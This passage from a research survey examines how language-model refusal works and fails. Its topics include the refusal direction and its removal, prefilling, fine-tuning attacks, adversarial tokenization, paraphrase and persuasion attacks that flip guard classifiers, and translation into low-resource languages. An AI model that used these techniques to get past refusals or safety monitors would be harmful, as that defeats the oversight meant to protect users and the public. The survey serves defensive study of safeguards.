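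A person with access to the parameters can make the removal permanent. On 159 harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the conversation, and was 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen, so it can compensate for some of the lost refusal in one model but not in another.

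The refusal direction may also partly explain how attacks on the request work. Arditi and colleagues found that adding computer-optimised text to a harmful request suppressed the direction at the later token positions, just before the model begins its answer. A user who cannot edit activations directly may still be able to change them through the request.

Later studies found that "a single direction" is too simple. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. They required that adding a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it produce answers to harmful requests without disturbing harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

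λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The cones had up to five dimensions. The researchers also found several directions that worked independently, in the sense that removing one did not alter the effect of another. A right angle between two directions was not enough to guarantee this, since later layers can mix them.

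In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way for different reasons. They computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

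Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same result. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. One direction is often enough to turn refusal up or down, although the model represents refusal in a more complicated way. Turning refusal up is a poor safeguard by itself because the model also refuses more harmless requests.

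### Training a model to recover

A repair can make compliant openings rarer, or it can make harm less likely after one has occurred. Qi and colleagues tried to do the latter with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built 256 examples in which a harmful request comes first, then the beginning of a harmful answer, then an abrupt refusal. Such text would hardly occur naturally. In half of the cases they left out the harmful beginning, and in the other half its length k varied between 1 and 100 tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers. Training minimised

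α × E[−log p(refusal | harmful request, first k harmful tokens)] + (1 − α) × E[−log p(earlier answer | harmless request)]

where E stands for an average over the examples and α was 0.2.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
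| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The low rates for supplied openings are partly expected, because that test closely resembled the training. The openings were beginnings of harmful answers, and their lengths fell within the range used in training. Results also depended on the requests. With a different set of requests, the success rate for optimised text fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, and for repeated sampling from 54.9% to 11.3%.

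General usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the grader preferred the model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But that comparison uses ordinary instructions, so it is a poor measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Other methods also try to extend refusal beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged version lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, the paper's measure of this suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged models also resisted prefilling better, as expected if the training had affected later tokens.

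*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn partway through the model's answer. The model's activations separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly at these tokens than at the tokens of the answer itself, and the separation improved as the harmful text grew longer. The method produced refusal rates near 100% even after long harmful openings. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still contain information that the answer is harmful, without using it to stop. An operator can use that information by inserting the tokens, but a person running an open-weight model privately can skip this step.

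None of this has made prefilling obsolete, as the 2026 tests of open-weight models by Struppek and colleagues show.

Later fine-tuning can also undo refusal. Qi and colleagues reduced this effect by changing the fine-tuning objective to strongly discourage changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the examples taught the model to comply only after a hidden trigger phrase, the rates with the trigger were 10.9% under the changed objective and 90.9% under the ordinary one.

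The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% without the constraint, but only to 3.2% with it. The summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without. On mathematics the loss was larger for Llama, whose accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without.

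*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a related approach but chooses which tokens to protect by how much their probabilities differ between the safety-trained and base models, wherever they occur in the answer. Such constraints suit a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can fine-tune the model without them.

### Repairs that use one token

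If one token can undo refusal, another might restore or control it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B to begin every answer with one of two special tokens, one announcing a refusal and the other an ordinary answer. Software reads the probability of the refusal token and inserts it whenever

p(refusal token | request) > T

where the operator chooses the threshold T. Lowering T produces more refusals, both correct and false, without any retraining. The researchers also trained versions with separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, which let an operator adjust each kind separately.

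They tested the method on 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. When the training data included harmless requests close to the boundary, models trained with the special tokens balanced correct and false refusals better than models trained without them. The rate of false refusals depends on T.

That test involved no jailbreaks, and many of the refusals were unrelated to safety, such as refusals to answer questions with missing information. The method also places the decision at the start of the answer, so an attacker who can supply the opening could bypass the decision or supply the token for an ordinary answer.

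Gu and colleagues force the first token of every new answer. They collect 72 refusals from a model, count how often each first token occurs, and draw the forced token from that distribution. This token is usually "I", which can begin a helpful answer as well as a refusal. The model generates the rest normally, so the method changes p(opening | request) and relies on the model's existing refusal behaviour.

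The researchers tried eight published jailbreaks on four models. The defence cut the average success rate from 79% to 8% for Vicuna-7B, from 51% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11% to 1% for Llama-2-7B. It was weakest against an attack that hides the request in a task such as completing a story.

| Model | Success of the hidden-task attack, without and with the forced token | Safe XSTest requests refused | Coding problems solved |
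|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% → 46% | 34.0% → 36.0% | 16.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% → 0% | 41.2% → 42.4% | 14.0% → 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% → 38% | 2.0% → 4.0% | 72.0% → 63.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% → 40% | 12.0% → 20.8% | 58.5% → 51.8% |

Gu and colleagues describe the side effects as slight, which is fair for Llama-2 but less so for the newer models. Gemma-2's false refusal rate rose by nearly nine percentage points, and Qwen2.5's coding score fell by about nine points, even after software had removed the unwanted introductory sentence. Scores on school mathematics hardly changed. On Llama-2, forcing one token reduced the quality score for ordinary answers by about 1.5%, forcing two reduced it by 11%, and forcing four by 23.5%.

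The success rates were measured by phrase matching, which would count an answer as harmless if it began with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful help. To check for this, two people read 50 answers per model that the method had counted as harmless, and they found no harmful text. A control experiment supports the choice of token. Under one attack on Vicuna-7B, forcing a neutral greeting reduced the success rate from 88% to 46%, while forcing the refusal-type token reduced it to 6%.

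There is less evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to a particular defence. In one test, the researchers told models to avoid the words that usually follow the forced token in a refusal. In another, they optimised text to make the model write a compliant phrase right after that token. Neither attack succeeded, and in the published example Llama-2 wrote the compliant phrase but then refused. However, the second test covered only 20 requests, and the researchers optimised the text on Llama-2 before reusing it on the other three models. Optimising text for each model would be a harder test. None of the eight main attacks supplied the start of the model's answer, so they did not test the defence against prefilling.

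Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, add a learned token in front of the model's input. The token is a list of numbers (4,096 in one example) rather than a word, and training adjusts these numbers while keeping the model's own parameters fixed. Training excludes unclear examples and gives more weight to difficult ones, so that the token helps the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful.

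Yu and colleagues tested this on nine models and ten datasets, including models that process images and models trained to reason at length. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness than earlier methods. They mainly aim to reduce false refusals, which the forced token tends to increase. Fewer false refusals would make a model more useful, but would not by themselves show that it resists a supplied opening or an attack designed around the learned token.

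## Why filters miss rewordings and unusual spellings

An operator who does not want to depend on a model's own refusals can put a filter in front of it. The simplest filter is a list of banned words, which is fast, needs no training, and lets anyone see why it blocked a request. But it blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones. A list that contains "kill" blocks the XSTest question about killing a Python process. The same list lets through a question about how to find out where someone has moved, even if the person asking wants to stalk a former partner, because none of the words is alarming. A worried relative might ask the question in exactly the same way.

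### How many versions a filter faces

Longer lists do not solve the problem. If each word in a ten-word sentence can be any of four near-synonyms, the sentence has 4^10 = 1,048,576 versions, and a list of banned sentences would need to include them all to cover this one request. A list of banned words would need only forty entries, but most of them would be ordinary words, so the list would block a lot of normal conversation. It would still miss a writer who described something instead of naming it.

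The same text can also be divided into tokens in many ways. The word "penguin" has six gaps between its seven letters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are up to 2^6 = 64 ways to divide it. The actual number is lower because every piece has to be in the tokenizer's vocabulary. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3, whose tokenizer always divides the word into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. A 50-character request can be divided in up to 2^49 ways, or about 563 trillion.

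Models can still understand many of these unusual divisions. Geh and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 15 multiple-choice questions, dividing each question at random in many different ways. Accuracy fell gradually as the divisions moved further from the standard one, so slightly unusual divisions lowered it only a little. Fifteen questions is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in all three models.

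Unusual divisions of text into tokens weakened Llama 3's refusals more than its understanding. Its responses to AdvBench requests averaged 0.023 with the standard division, on a scale by Souly and colleagues that runs from 0 for a refusal to 1. The average rose to 0.275 with divisions that the researchers had chosen to weaken refusal. Geh and colleagues suggest that safety training changes how a model responds to the standard division, the only one it normally sees, and carries over only partly to others.

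An ordinary user cannot choose how text is split into tokens, because the service runs its own tokenizer on whatever the user types. Only someone who feeds tokens directly to the model, usually the person running it, can choose the split. A word list would not detect a different split, since the text stays the same. Users can change the split indirectly by misspelling a word, which also gets past a list that looks for exact matches.

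### What a guard classifier learns

A guard classifier processes the whole text, without needing a list, and computes a probability that the text is unsafe. The surrounding software blocks anything above a threshold the operator sets. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations, so a classifier that has learned from one request for help with fraud can flag another that shares hardly any words with it.

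However, a classifier can learn to rely on the wrong feature, just as a model that learns refusal from examples can. For instance, it may rely on a style that happens to occur mostly under one label in the training data. The classifier then works well on new texts that resemble that data but can fail on others.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard classifiers on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy differed by just 6.5 percentage points between the two groups. A ranking based on public prompts can therefore be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

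Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the classifiers' training data. This is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder even for a classifier that had never seen the public ones, because all but ten were harmful and many presented the request as academic research or business work. The exact figures also need some caution, because the counts for the study's five sources add up to 1,545 prompts, while the stated total is 1,445.

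Two of the ten classifiers, including the Granite model, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. Many guard classifiers are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write a label, and they can still write other things.

A classifier can also give different verdicts on texts that mean the same thing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase answers and measured how often at least one paraphrase reversed a classifier's verdict. In one example, a classifier gave a safety score of 0.98 to a plain apology and refusal, but an unsafe score of 0.41 to another refusal that contained the word "unsafe".

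Across six classifiers, paraphrasing reversed fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts but between 36% and 75% of confident "unsafe" ones. Reversals from "unsafe" to "safe" are the dangerous ones because they let harmful text through. Their rates are probably imprecise, since round values such as 50% and 75% suggest that few answers were confidently rated "unsafe". Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the original text, because a small model both wrote and checked them.

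Deliberate changes can have the same effect. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, found that slightly altered spellings reversed the verdicts of some text classifiers, but classifiers with one type of tokenizer were unaffected. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), also from HiddenLayer, found that added tokens could turn some guard verdicts from unsafe to safe or the reverse. The researchers attributed this to unbalanced training data.

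Even when a filter correctly flags an attack prompt, it may add little protection. In tests for their survey of external checks, Wang and colleagues found that an early version of Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attack prompts sent to Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%, evidently because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### Testing filters on requests that a model answers

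A filter matters most for the harmful requests that the model would answer, yet standard tests count every harmful request equally. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore first identified which requests a model would answer and then measured how many of those the filters caught.

The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions. The indirect version implied the aim, the direct one stated it plainly, and the blunt one spelled it out in strong language. One version was the original request, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and another checked that all three asked for the same thing.

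Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests (52.6%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 12 of the blunt ones (1.9%). For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one.

Karne then tested seven monitors that examined only the request. Four were guard classifiers, and the other three used Gemma's own activations. Two of those three were probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. The third, Latent Guard, compared the activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. For a fair comparison, Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

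| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Caught among indirect requests the model refused | Caught among indirect requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
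| Linear probe | 43% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect, which is also when the model answered most. Even among the indirect requests, each monitor caught more of those the model refused than of those it answered. The best monitor missed 44% of the 344 requests, and the worst missed 93%.

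gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused indirect requests only 1.1 times as often as answered ones, and the ratio was 1.0 when Karne repeated the test with another model, Qwen3-32B. Repeated runs of gpt-oss-safeguard also disagreed on 17% to 25% of requests near the threshold. The claim that monitors mainly duplicate the model's refusals is much better supported for Llama Guard 3 and the probes.

A monitor can do well on a common summary measure and still miss many harmful requests. The measure is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. WildGuard reached 0.96 on the 344 indirect requests but missed more than half of them. Harmful requests can score higher than most harmless ones and still fall below the threshold at which software blocks them.

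### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Karne checked whether indirect wording had turned the requests into milder ones that the model was right to answer by having the answers graded against the original requests. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people also compared answers with the original requests. One judged that 194 of 200 answers gave what the original asked for in a usable form, and the other judged that all 198 they rated did.

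The two people separately compared 100 sets of the three wordings. One judged that all three wordings asked for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other judged that they did in all 100.

Together these checks answer most of the objection. For the remaining 47 requests, at least one automatic grader found nothing harmful, so softening may have made some answers milder. A usable answer also would not necessarily help a person do serious damage. The study changed the framing of many requests as well as their vocabulary, because an indirect version could use a hypothetical or fictional setting.

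The objection could also apply within the indirect versions, where the model might have answered the less serious requests while the monitors flagged the more serious ones. Karne therefore divided the requests into eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. In every category, the four guard classifiers taken together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Differences between categories cannot explain the result, although requests within a category may still differ in seriousness.

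The indirect version differs more reliably from the other two than the direct and blunt versions differ from each other. The two people usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but one put all three versions in the intended order for only 38% of the sets and the other for only 33%, compared with 17% for guessing.

Karne also left out 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the language model refused to rewrite, so the results provide little evidence about that subject. Each conversation was in English and consisted of a single request.

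### Why the model and the monitors miss the same requests

Karne looked for the cause in the activations by computing a direction for harmfulness, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, and measuring how far each request lay along it. The unit was the standard deviation of the values for ordinary prompts.

Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 on this scale, and those it answered averaged 1.2. The 344 requests scored 3.8 lower on average in the softer wording that the model answered than in the blunt wording. Latent Guard flags requests that score above about 2.1 on the same direction, so it misses many of the requests that the model fails to recognise. The equivalent measure inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened.

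To test whether bluntness itself could change a verdict, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions. Karne then added this difference to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests originally, 91% with half of the difference added, and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

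Repeating the experiment with a difference computed only from indirect and blunt wordings of harmless requests raised the share to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording as a sign of danger even in harmless requests. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that one unrelated alarming word can make models refuse more often. But the experiment is one intervention on one classifier, and Karne presents it as support for this explanation, not proof.

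If monitors share this weakness, adding a second one may help less than expected. Karne compared all 21 pairs of monitors, keeping each pair's combined false alarm rate at 1%. Flagging a request when either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores beat it for one pair, which missed 133 of the 344 requests instead of 153. How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often both miss the same requests, which has to be calculated separately.

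### Persuasion as a form of rewording

A person can also leave the request unchanged and alter the words around it. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion methods that work on people also make models more likely to help with something they should refuse. The study, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on.

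The researchers asked for help making six regulated substances, each from a different category. They tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, praise and a sense of shared identity. For each principle they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt, meant to be similar in length, tone and context, that did not. They ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations

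Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. A language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated reasonably well (about 0.73) with those of two human raters.

Commitment had the largest effect. Getting the model to agree to an easier, related request first raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Shared identity raised compliance from 23% to 45%, and appeals to what other people do raised it from 57% to 76%. The other four principles added between 7 and 10 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating this as a general ranking, since the effects depended on how they worded each prompt.

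The result for commitment is also harder to interpret than the others. Its prompt included an earlier exchange in which the model helped with related chemistry, while the control contained only the request. That extra context may have affected the result apart from any pressure to be consistent. Excluding commitment, the average rise for the other six principles is about 12 points, so the overall finding does not depend on it.

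The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, because persuasion cannot have a visible effect at either extreme. The starting rate of 35.3% is therefore not typical of dangerous requests. In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Lennart Meincke says that people "can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques". The data support this for requests that the models already sometimes helped with, but do not show that persuasion works on requests that a model consistently refuses.

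An earlier study by the same group found a larger rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%, in GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning. That study used a different mix of requests, one of which only asked the model to insult the user, so the smaller rise in the newer study can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The newer models' reasoning did sometimes include comments on the attempt.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up these responses from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative behaviour. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data, nor did they test separate filters. Their prompts still named the substance, so a filter using a list of regulated substances could have caught them, but it would also have blocked ordinary questions from students and pharmacists.

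### Better filters and what they cost

The quickest change an operator can make is to lower the filter's threshold. When Karne let WildGuard flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it missed 39 of the 344 requests, down from 177. Llama Guard 3 improved much less with the same change and still missed 272. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, this change would raise false refusals from 10,000 to 100,000.

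A threshold also depends on what the operator treats as ordinary traffic. When Karne set it using a second collection of conversations, again allowing a false positive rate of 1%, WildGuard missed 258 requests. A classifier's published false positive rate may therefore not hold for another company's users.

Training can improve the classifier itself. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned guard classifiers to give all paraphrases of an answer nearly the same score. If p_i is the score for paraphrase i and t is a shared target, training minimised the average distance

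(1/n) × Σ |p_i − t|

over the n paraphrases. The choice of target was important. Using the average score made verdicts more consistent partly by moving everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The researchers instead used a more cautious target that usually lay closer to the less safe scores. For the larger Llama Guard 3 this cut the average rate of reversed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised accuracy on a standard test from 72.5% to 74.5%.

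Consistency training helped only partly with styles that were absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. On these styles, Llama Guard 3 reversed 37.0% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, down from 58.3%, and 10.0% of its confident "safe" ones, up from 6.5%. The training therefore reduced the more dangerous error but somewhat increased false refusals.

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on requests in all three wordings and tested it on requests outside the training data. The threshold again allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

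| Data used for retraining | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Safe XSTest requests flagged | Average caught on 24 other harmful test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
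| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful requests in its training data appeared in three wordings, the classifier caught almost all harmful requests but also flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect ones. Most of the indirect wording in its training data was labelled "unsafe", so it learned to treat such wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings eliminated most of these false positives.

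After retraining on harmful requests, the classifier also flagged many more of the safe XSTest questions because of their alarming words, such as the one about a Python process. A common remedy is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, and Karne tried 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a collection made to measure false refusals. Adding them to the version with both sets of three wordings barely reduced the false alarms on XSTest and wiped out the gain on the 24 other test sets. When they were added to the version with only the original wordings, the share of answered indirect requests that the classifier caught fell to 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to a harmful subject, so the classifier had apparently learned that this style was safe.

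The last row of the table shows a better remedy, in which harmless requests with alarming words also appeared in all three wordings. This halved the false alarms on XSTest to 4.8%, still well above the original 0.4%. In general, each style of wording should occur under both labels. Feng and colleagues had found the same kind of imbalance in WildGuardMix.

The 98% and 89% figures may overstate the benefit, because the same language model wrote the indirect versions for both training and testing. The classifier could have learned that model's style as well as the general idea. The improvement on the 24 other test sets, from 44% to 55% with both sets of three wordings, is probably a better guide to the benefit on new requests.

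Another way to improve a filter is to have it reason about a request before labelling it. GuardReasoner does this, and it gave the best protection of the filters that Wang and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B. When it checked requests before they reached the model, attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% without a filter. It was also among the slowest filters and used the most memory. WildGuard, which labels a request without reasoning first, came close at 14.3% and caused much less delay.

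Both filters flagged harmless prompts relatively often, though less often than one version of the SelfDefend filter, which blocked 22.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. An attack that spread a request over several messages and adjusted it along the way succeeded more than 90% of the time with either filter in place.

A filter can also check the model's answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the request was indirect. Karne's monitors checked only requests, so the study does not show how many of the 344 an answer filter would have caught. In tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard did slightly worse on answers than on requests, and 15.8% of attacks succeeded when it checked answers, but those attacks did not rely mainly on soft wording. Checking answers also takes longer because the filter has to wait for the model to finish writing.

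## Refusal measured across languages

Translating a request changes its words but keeps most of its meaning. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. Deng and colleagues reported similar failures using MultiJail, a set of 315 unsafe English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. These results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, and they do not establish why translation gets past refusals. A model might fail to recognise the translated request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. The responses alone don't show which failure occurred, and each needs a different fix.

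### Three models in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They first measured the gap, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in English and in machine translations into 22 other languages. Developers rarely publish how much text they train on in each language, so the researchers grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, each make up more than 1% of it, and medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

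| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models and languages. Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refused 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether a request was harmful. Its higher rate in Yoruba, 43.5%, is no better, because it also refused 39.8% of the harmless requests in that language. On average, the three models refused about 10% of the harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so these results do not show how the models treat harmless requests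 that sound dangerous.

GPT-4o mini classified the answers as refusals or not. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 600 answers in the low-resource languages. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, it labelled an answer a refusal and the annotators did not, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. Aziz and colleagues also regraded four of the six low-resource languages with Qwen3Guard, and each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests changed by less than four percentage points. The rate for harmless requests was less stable, rising by 12 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama. Some results for single languages also depend heavily on the grader. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests in Japanese was only 57.0% when graded by GPT-4o mini, but 38 points higher when graded by PolyGuard, a multilingual guard classifier.

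The translation tests by Nguyen and colleagues showed that a model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. GPT-4o mini was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals. The 43.9% is therefore the refusal rate, and an attacker would have got usable help in fewer than the remaining 56.1% of cases.

### A score that still sorts requests

To see whether the models recognised the harm, Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness score. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done to find the refusal direction, but pooled requests in the ten high-resource languages. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction v. If h(x) is the activation for a request x, its score is the projection

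s(x) = h(x)ᵀv

which measures how far the activation lies in the harmful direction. The direction also affects behaviour. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

The researchers then applied the score to the other languages and calculated how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one in the same language. Guessing would give 50%. The result was above 85% in most languages and well above 50% in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

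As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose that harmful requests in English score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, and that the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the score still separates them almost perfectly, but hardly any harmful request scores above 6. In all three models, harmful requests did score lower on average in the low-resource languages. Karne found a similar drop when harmful English requests used softer wording.

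Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. This is good evidence that the information about harm was present and that its strength mattered. The paper's title slightly overstates the results, which rule out a missing representation of harm but not a weak one, since a lower score is a weaker representation.

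### Recalibrating the score

If the scores have only shifted, a different threshold for each language should recover much of the lost refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a small classifier that uses ten directions, rather than one, from the high-resource languages. They set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Without changing the model's parameters, software adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful and removes it otherwise.

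The method was judged by selective refusal, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refused everything would score zero.

| Method, average over six low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selective refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Classifier with high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
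| Classifier with 64 examples in the target language | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, an earlier method, with the same examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |

CAST did no better than no intervention. The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama, whose selective refusal fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and rose to 41.5 with them.

The researchers report that the change did not make the models less useful, because their accuracy on translated exam questions stayed almost the same. But the three models had answered only 23% to 35% of those questions correctly before the change, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

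The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of such requests, but the model did not refuse them even after the software added the direction. In Amharic, the worst case, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, yet 52.1% of all harmful requests were flagged but not refused. A new threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but not most of Qwen's. The method also needs access to activations, so only whoever runs the model can apply it.

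### A study that found almost no English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured three models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also plotted a fourth model's activations and had native speakers read its answers, but they left it out of these measurements. For English and for each African language, they subtracted the average activation for safe text from the average for harmful requests. If r_en is the English difference and r_ℓ the difference in another language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

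(r_enᵀr_ℓ) / (r_enᵀr_en) × 100%

A value of 100% means harm shifts the activations along the English direction as far as it does in English. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the other way. With literal translations, 11 of the 12 model-language pairs were below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

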